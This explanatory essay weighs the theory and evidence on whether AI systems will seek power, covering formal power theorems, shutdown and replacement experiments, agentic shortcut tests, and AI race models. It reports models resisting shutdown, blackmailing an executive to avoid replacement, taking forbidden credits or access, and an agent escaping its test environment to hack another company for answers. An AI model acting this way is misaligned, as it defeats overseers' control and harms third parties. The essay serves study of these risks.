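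"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves a result about agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. For any given final state, most ways of rearranging the rewards among states lead the agent to end up elsewhere. An agent can't leave shutdown once it has entered, so avoiding it as a final state means never entering. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches only a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different situations. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to dodge the ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's score. The preference for keeping options open depends on how much the agent values future rewards. With the discount factor γ at zero, an agent looks only at the very next state, and if rewards follow the same distribution everywhere, it is as likely to prefer one branch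 as the other.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the average reward an agent could go on to collect from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E averages over possible reward functions. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two independent draws.

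This definition of power does not guarantee that agents seek it. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one state has power 3/4 and another 2/3, yet going to the more powerful state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 when the reward function is drawn at random.

The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, and real AIs do neither. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the second assumption, extending the results to many "retargetable" decision-makers, meaning ones that can be directed at different goals by changing their parameters. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose work on trained agents Clark also describes, argue that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their work brings the mathematics closer to real AIs, but they assume that the agent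 learns such a goal and reasons from it.

The word "most" is a bigger problem than the assumption of optimality. It means counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and training need not weight them equally. Turner and colleagues accept this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that gives no bad incentive to seek power. They also state that they have not proved that superintelligent AIs will seek power.

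Thorstad illustrates the point with a moral example. Somebody who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if we swapped the two numbers. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, the great majority of rearrangements favour a crime. But the longer list doesn't make the person more likely to become a criminal, because a good upbringing doesn't rule out crimes one by one. This case corresponds to the bottom row of the table above.

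Another of Thorstad's examples replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has a thousand rooms and the other branch has three outcomes, an AI with random preferences chooses Dreamland 99.7% of the time. If real AIs behaved this way, developers could make them safe just by telling them about Dreamland. Real AIs presumably wouldn't, because a sensible AI would regard the thousand rooms as much the same. But then the number of outcomes on each branch depends on which ones the AI's goals treat as different.

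Defenders of the theorems can reply that most goals about the outside world distinguish between ways of arranging it, while few distinguish between ways of counting sheep. This seems true, and it is a weaker assumption than a specific claim about what the AI wants. But it is still an assumption about goals, so the result no longer follows from ignorance alone.

### Power when nobody knows the goal

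Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the thesis without relying on rewards that add up over time. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and maximises its expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing the utilities at random under three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is. No range of utility functions may have zero probability. The agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes, since it would then have no goals.

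Power is a convergent instrumental goal in two precise senses, where an agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. First, if one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random utilities is strictly more likely to choose the position that offers more, though it may not care about the extra. Second, if the better position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending the range in every direction, insofar as they help with any goal.

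Real choices are rarely so tidy, because nearly everything an agent does closes off some possibilities. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals is likelier to choose. With four possible outcomes, the proof comes down to this choice:

- Veto: rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3.
- Boost: raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the other three at 1/6.

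Suppose an AI is easy to please and finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0). Its expected utility is 1 with the veto and only 5/6 with the boost. An AI that is hard to please, and finds one outcome perfect and three worthless, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. We therefore can't say which option gives more power until we know something about what the AI wants, or at least what kind of goals its training tends to produce.

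An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when more power is available to it. Absolute power would let it bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility can do better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose that *H* in the inequality is zero, control would bring a utility of 1, and failure would bring 0. An AI that expects 0.2 from cooperating will gamble on any chance of success above 20%, while one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. As Tarsney recognises, a great deal therefore depends on how well the AI would do without seeking power. The arguments apply far better to an AI that could easily overpower everyone than to one AI among many in a world where grabbing power is dangerous and nobody can hope to get much of it.

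An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza, and each would give way to anyone who asked for a particular topping, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Biases without guarantees

Gallow asks much the same question as Tarsney but finds the arguments less convincing. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly drawn desires that can concern how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. In a single decision between any two acts, Sia's desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This doesn't contradict the 3/4 example, because the AI there chooses among four complete plans, three of which begin by staying on.

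Random desires make some choices more likely than others, and Gallow finds three such biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. These biases can be slight. In Gallow's example of the first bias, the probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so even the most likely act has less than an even chance of being chosen. With three acts, no act's probability can fall below 25%.

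The bias towards keeping one's desires comes from the same mechanism as branch counting. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. Changing leads to one possible outcome, while keeping lets her choose the better of two. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

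Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. A preference for having more choices later does not imply a preference for staying alive. In Gallow's counterexample, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans starts with the safe option, while many start with pulling the trigger, so if her desires are random and she sticks to her plans, she will probably pull it.

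Tarsney gives a different argument about survival. A dead agent can do nothing more, and a living one could presumably get the same result by doing nothing, so survival offers everything that death does and usually more. But the assumption that doing nothing has the same result as dying can fail, for example if developers would replace a switched-off AI with a more capable one that has the same goal. Staying on, even idle, would prevent the replacement, so shutdown would serve the AI's goal better.

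Clark answers Gallow without drawing desires at random. Except in the replacement case just given, if a goal takes time to achieve, shutdown before then makes success less likely, whatever the goal. This gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and Clark concedes that direction alone isn't a prediction. The argument also applies only to agents that can rank all their options. Clark notes that it does not cover AIs with deliberately incomplete preferences, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed as a way to make AIs accept shutdown.

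Clark's reply seems to be the best defence of the modest thesis. It relies on the ordinary fact that projects fail if nobody finishes them, rather than on a claim about what a randomly chosen mind would do, which nobody has much reason to care about. But it falls far short of showing that AI would cause a catastrophe, since an AI with a reason to keep running might hide, bargain, or finish its work faster. Gallow and Thorstad both doubt that eliminating or disempowering people would even keep an AI's options open, since other agents can give it choices as well as threaten it.

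### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

Carlsmith's argument has misalignment as a separate premise and doesn't depend on random goals, so the question is what a *misaligned* AI would do. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it would hardly overthrow humanity for that reason. Catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about people losing control (a low *H*) or one that values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs everything else (a huge *G*).

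Safety researchers give two reasons why someone might build such an AI. The first is that developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad recounts how an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered was rewarded according to how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. The second is that a goal that works in training can fail elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys too, and in a place with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

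Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen but sees no reason to think they will become catastrophic. The agents in these examples were very simple, and language models understand a great deal about morality. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that cures cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

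This is good evidence that advanced AIs won't misread instructions the way Russell's example suggests, but much weaker evidence about what they will want. The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands ethics perfectly and isn't motivated by it, and an AI with bad goals would have strong reason to give the same answer as GPT-4o. Thorstad grants that such an AI would be unlikely to announce its plans. A better test would measure what models do when they have something to gain, and researchers have run many such tests.

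People who worry about power-seeking also have an answer to the bank robbery example. Having several goals restrains an agent only if at least one of them opposes the act. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank out of concern for other people, not because of having many interests. An AI that wanted only proofs, paperclips and tidy code would have three goals but no moral objection to robbery. The two sides disagree about whether training reliably gives AIs a goal that restrains them.

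They also disagree about how many AIs must seek power for the argument to work. Thorstad's catastrophic pursuit concerns "a wide range" of intelligent agents, but Carlsmith's premise 4 requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways. If one of them could succeed alone, the danger would remain even if most AIs didn't seek power. If it couldn't, the argument depends more on premise 5, that the problem grows until humanity loses control. Tarsney similarly observes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but nobody, including Tarsney, has derived that figure for real AIs, and the 3/4 in the branch example is not an estimate for them either.

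Whether a concern for people restrains an AI from taking resources depends largely on whether its goals have a natural limit. An AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk gains so little from extra resources that a modest concern for people would outweigh the gain. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible can always use another computer. If it values each further digit as much as the last, *G* keeps growing with the resources within reach, and a concern for people that was strong enough to restrain it in a small laboratory may not restrain it when it could take a planet's resources. Most jobs that customers would pay for are more like delivering milk, but maximizing a company's profit is an exception.

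So even if we don't know an AI's goals, we can still defend the claim that staying on and having more resources would be useful to it. If an AI plans ahead and wants something that takes time, it will usually have some reason to stay on and to accept more resources when it gives up nothing to get them. The claim that it will pursue these things holds only in part, for choices where one option offers clearly more than another with little sacrifice or risk. To support any stronger claim, people need to find out how strongly training makes an AI averse to taking control from them, whether its goals have limits, and what it would lose by trying and failing. They also need to estimate its chance of success, which depends as much on their own security as on the AI.

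## Instrumental goals in the behaviour of AI systems

In experiments, language models sometimes resist shutdown or take resources that nobody gave them. Researchers can produce this behaviour more easily than they can explain it. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown halfway through a list of maths problems. It may have reasoned that it can't finish the list if it stops running, as instrumental convergence predicts. Or it may have misread its instructions, copied what robots do in stories, or mistaken the shutdown notice for part of the test.

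Behaviour counts as evidence for instrumental convergence only if it serves some further goal, so it should become rarer when it stops being useful. It should also appear under many goals and instructions, and persist after researchers clarify ambiguous prompts and remove cues to imitate or role-play. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, add that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently, so the setting should look like ordinary work.

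A single rate of bad behaviour can't meet these conditions. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend changing one feature of a scenario at a time and measuring how the behaviour shifts. They also warn that this comparison can mislead. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to rework them until some appeared. Part of a reworked scenario's effect comes from chance details, so almost any later change will weaken it. If researchers then remove the threat of shutdown and the model behaves better, the threat may have played no part in the original misbehaviour.

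### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the team gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

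Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar set-up 1,000 times per condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without advance warning, the model went straight into the shutdown in 7% of runs. Any other action counted as a failure, including trying to hand in the answers early, so the other 93% were not all sabotage. With a warning and an instruction to comply, the figure rose to 84%. It reached 100% when the prompt also explained how to carry out the shutdown and made clear that it mattered more than the maths, and it stayed there when they told the model that a newer one would replace it. The same instructions stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, across 500 runs each.

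With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that set-up is probably below about 0.3%. Doubt about the shutdown notice may explain the earlier failures. In 89% of those that followed an advance warning, Gemini's written reasoning included doubt about whether the notice was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well when they tried them.

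Commenters on their post debated what the clearer instructions had removed. One argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence all along and merely gave more weight to an explicit order. If so, developers can forbid particular unwanted means, but never every one that a clever system will find. Another commenter distinguished a narrow tendency, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general one, in which training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. The narrow tendency is enough to explain the results. The first commenter replied that the distinction hardly matters, because a system that works out in each new task that survival is useful will behave much like one with a general tendency to preserve itself.

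Where the goal comes from affects what people can do about the problem. If it comes from the prompt, whoever writes the prompt can also limit how the system pursues it, which worked in this experiment. Such limits might work less well against an inclination left by training.

The results of an Anthropic experiment are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Models read fictional company emails and learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities. Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain this either, because a successor with the same priorities would carry on the work. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the successor, which would be an instrumental reason to avoid replacement. Others immediately stated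 that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on tasks closer to office work. They designed seven jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent short of cloud-computing credits could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could keep a machine running past its scheduled shutdown. Some of the other shortcuts have less to do with survival or resources. Each model did each job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

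| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut useful but forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| As baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| As baseline, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| As baseline, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success critical, with existential language added | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
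| As baseline, but with the official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The comparison between the two conditions with permission is the closest to a direct test of the thesis, because they differ in whether the shortcut helps. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't, as one would expect if they chose it as a means to an end. Dramatic language about the stakes made no visible difference, but blocking the official route raised the count from 4 to 37. Even then, agents did not take the shortcut in more than four out of five runs. When each was 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the job unfinished.

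Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for none. Clearer rules reduced shortcuts here too. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the job was stuck.

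Directly threatening a model with termination seems to have little effect, on average, on how often it seeks access, resources or continued operation beyond what its task needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured this behaviour in seven models over 2,800 computer-administration tasks. After correction for false alarms, rates ranged from 0% to about 5.6% across models. Before correction, the average rate was 2% in the baseline condition and 1% when the prompt warned the model that too many failures would lead to its termination.

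The highest rate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly reflects an error of interpretation, since the model tended to start later tasks in the queue without waiting for instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat of termination. When its pass rate fell below the threshold, it often went back and tried to repair tasks it had failed, and openly wrote that it was doing so to raise its score. So a model can act on a reason to keep running by doing more of its assigned work.

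### Roles, wording and training

Rates are much higher in a test that asks models for a judgement instead of giving them a task to carry out. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own role both times in 3.5% of cases, the lowest rate, and a fast version of Grok 4 did so in 77.7%, the highest. Telling one model, Qwen3-30B, to accept replacement cut its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%.

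The experiment shows that the assigned role changes the model's verdict, but the prompt begins by telling the model which system it is, which comes close to asking for role-play. A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would also score close to 100%. A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement. In a version with real models and their published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by weaker ones.

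Järviniemi and colleagues tried to measure how much of such behaviour is strategic. They took more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios, such as one where a model could suppress a message recommending its discontinuation. They varied six features that should matter to an agent reasoning about means and ends, such as a threat to replace it, and six others, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well. The second group includes explicit instructions not to misbehave, which an agent with a goal might well take into account, so the result doesn't mean that half the behaviour is irrational. But a threat to the AI and whether the misbehaviour would succeed should both matter a lot to an agent trying to survive, and neither was among the features with the largest effects.

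Training can make instrumental reasoning more or less common in a language model's answers. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They used 76 scenarios devised by He and colleagues in 2025 to test 16 saved versions of an open model, OLMo-3, from successive stages of its training. Instrumental reasoning, such as plans to evade shutdown or deceive a supervisor, appeared in 25.0% of answers after the model had learned from example answers and in 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, the share peaked at 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%.

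The figures are rough, because the two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. They are still evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always increases this behaviour. They are weaker evidence about AIs that run long projects, since a model solving a maths problem has little use for extra resources or for staying in operation longer.

Developers can also train models directly to preserve themselves. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained on answers treating their continued operation as worth preserving, and that then showed self-preserving behaviour in 36 new scenarios. One model, working on a university help desk, repeatedly recommended that the university keep it available, though the user had asked only for a short incident note. Ordinary training text could have a similar but milder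 effect, because it describes many people who want to live and to save others. Fortune (2026) reports this explanation for experiments at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models left its cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes two specialists who disagree about whether the agent went "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, thinks it did not, because it cheated to do what OpenAI had asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious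 goals of its own.

On either description, the agent used unwanted means to an assigned goal. Access to another company's systems was useful because the answers were there, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent sought the access for any later purpose. Of the three versions of the thesis, the incident illustrates usefulness and a single case of pursuit, but it falls far short of catastrophic pursuit.

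The incident is better evidence than most experiments in one respect, because the systems the models broke into belonged to a real company. But OpenAI had loosened the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the assigned task was itself hacking. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a model doing ordinary work would do the same. It does show that an AI can do damage its developers never intended without having a lasting goal of gaining power.

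### An early form of the tendency, or a product of the set-up?

Someone who expects AIs to seek power can see early signs of it in this behaviour. Models already choose some means because they are useful, and they use forbidden means more often when the permitted ones fail. This seems to happen more on harder tasks. In the tests by Azarm and colleagues, the rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer, though some of this may be due to Gemini's confusion. As AIs take on longer projects, survival and resources will be useful to more of them.

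A sceptic can answer that the results depend too much on particular models and prompts to reveal a general tendency. UK AISI, the institute behind Järviniemi's study, acknowledges the criticisms that researchers in this field find the behaviour by searching for it and that even alarming cases often have a benign explanation.

Both views can be right up to a point. Everything a language model does is in some sense a product of its training, and rewarding finished tasks is an obvious way to teach it to value whatever helps to finish them. The views differ on how far the behaviour extends beyond the cases that produced it, which some observations would help to settle.

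| What researchers could vary | If it is an early form of the tendency | If it is a product of training or set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would serve the assigned goal | The model accepts or even seeks shutdown | It still resists, from habit or imitation |
| Resistance could not change the outcome | Attempts become rarer | Attempts stay about as common |
| More capable models, trained in the same way | The behaviour grows, under unrelated goals | There is no regular trend |
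| Training text without stories of AIs that want to survive | It returns once projects are long enough | It stays rare |

The existing results are mixed. The finding of 17 shortcuts against one favours an early form of the tendency, but blackmail by a model whose successor would share its goals looks more like imitation or bad reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that stronger models were more sensitive to a conflict between their goals and people's, but not more sensitive to strategic features as a group. Overall, the evidence is fairly good for a narrow tendency to use unwanted means to complete an assigned task, and weak for a standing drive to survive or gain resources.

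Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the behaviour. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The reviewers add that such evidence may be impossible to get responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test would have to give the AI a real chance to do harm.

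## Competitive pressure on safety

How an AI behaves depends partly on how carefully its developer trains, tests and guards it, and that care takes time and money. Competitive pressure is the incentive to spend less on safety because a rival may otherwise win. If the pressure is strong, developers may use systems that they themselves consider too risky, which would help explain why anyone would deploy a misaligned AI. We can check this claim against more behaviour than we can for instrumental convergence, because it is about companies and governments rather than machines that mostly don't exist yet.

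### A race between two teams

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe their situation:

- Capability, *c*: how good a team is at building AI. The model draws it at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*: how much care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the team wins, *s* is also the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
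- Enmity, *e*: how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s*, its ability minus its level of safety, wins, so taking more care slows a team down. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. When μ, the importance of ability relative to safety, is large, ability decides most races and a team gains little by taking less care.

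Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (They thought this close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.) A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But one time in *n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

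s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, and μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team wins half the races and its AI works in half of those, for an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that drops to 0.4 wins about 60% of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.238. If it rises to 0.6, its expected payoff falls to 0.243. Neither team gains by changing its safety level alone. With complete safety, each team could expect 0.5, but a team that then lowered its level to 0.9 could expect about 0.54, so complete safety won't last unless something holds both teams to it.

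With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while a little extra speed helps it as much as before.

Knowledge can raise the danger too. The table gives the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | μ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
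|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety enough to overtake. A team that knows none of the capabilities, including its own, has to allow for the possibility that it is far ahead or far behind, in which case cutting safety would gain it nothing.

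Even in this small model, more teams don't always mean more danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With μ at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Two other results hold under all three assumptions about knowledge: the danger never rises when enmity falls or when capability matters more. But all three versions, like Levins's models, share an assumption, in this case that safety slows teams down.

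### What the result needs

Competition puts pressure on safety only when being first is worth a lot, safety slows a team down, and nobody can enforce a common standard. The harm doesn't strictly have to fall on others, though people usually add that condition. In the model, the winner gambles even though it would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone. A real company would probably gamble more, because most victims of a disaster would have no stake in its profits.

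Changing any of these conditions can weaken the pressure or reverse it. Consider liability. Suppose that a court makes whoever causes a disaster lose a further amount *L*. With two teams, and μ and *e* at 1, the equilibrium becomes

s = (1 + 3L)/(2 + 2L)

A penalty half the size of the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to about 17%, and a penalty as large as the prize removes it. This works only if the company can pay and a court still exists to enforce the penalty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation and thinks that neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that liability by itself doesn't align the incentives.

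Customers can also change the trade-off. If buyers reward careful developers so much that safety slows a team only half as much, the two teams in the example choose complete safety. If buyers refuse to buy an unsafe product, safety helps a team to win. But customers pay for safety that they can see and that protects them. A bank will pay for an assistant that keeps its records private, but has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

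An agreement is the most obvious remedy, since complete safety doubles both teams' expected payoffs. Each team would gain at most about 0.04 by cheating, so a modest penalty would deter it if a monitor caught every cheat. Verifying compliance would be harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In the model, teams are safer when they don't know each other's capability, but Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can also destroy the trust an agreement needs.

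### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people to play a similar game. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

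The two researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Neither the maximum risk nor the players' general attitude to risk made a detectable difference. In further exploration of the data, players' odds of choosing Unsafe were a little under twice as high if their rival had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks. Despite the paper's title, that finding is fragile, because its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included each player's first choice.

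Since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful. The risk also fell on whoever took it. The results tentatively suggest that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another.

### Handing decisions to AI

Competition might also take control away from people even if there is no race to be first and no AI seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also need people, because companies depend on workers and on customers with wages, and states depend on taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

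If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, this dependence ends. Suppose a freight company's managers approve every route and price. A competitor lets an AI make these decisions, quotes within seconds and charges less, so the first company must do the same or shrink. Its managers don't want humanity to lose influence, and the AI needn't want that either. Other companies and government departments are making the same choice for the same reason.

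Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape laws and public opinion, while a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might remain rich through shares or state payments and still have less and less control over what the economy does. At worst, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

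Companies will surely delegate decisions to AI when it pays, as they already let algorithms trade shares and recommend products. The argument's claim that people couldn't take those decisions back is much less certain. Shareholders still own a company that an AI runs, and a law requiring human approval would bind every domestic competitor at once, so none would lose business to another by obeying it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and that companies would have an incentive to influence the state in their favour.

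The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did much of the work, institutions would still need them. More direct evidence against the claim would be a highly competitive industry where AI has done almost all the work for years and people can still change the industry's course when they want to.

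### Promises that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have stated in writing how they might respond to a less careful rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, examined the published safety policies of thirteen developers. At least six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had policies that measured risk partly against competitors' models.

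In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its safeguards if another developer has a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed something similar only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind, by contrast, deleted a line in September 2025 that made its precautions depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept a narrower provision about security.

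The companies' reasoning is partly sound, because restricting one model does little good if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's. Williams and colleagues reply that companies can't reliably judge a rival's model or see all its safeguards, and that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users. They also worry that small increases in risk will compound. If companies treat a 5% rise in total risk as negligible, ten such rises increase it by 63%. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

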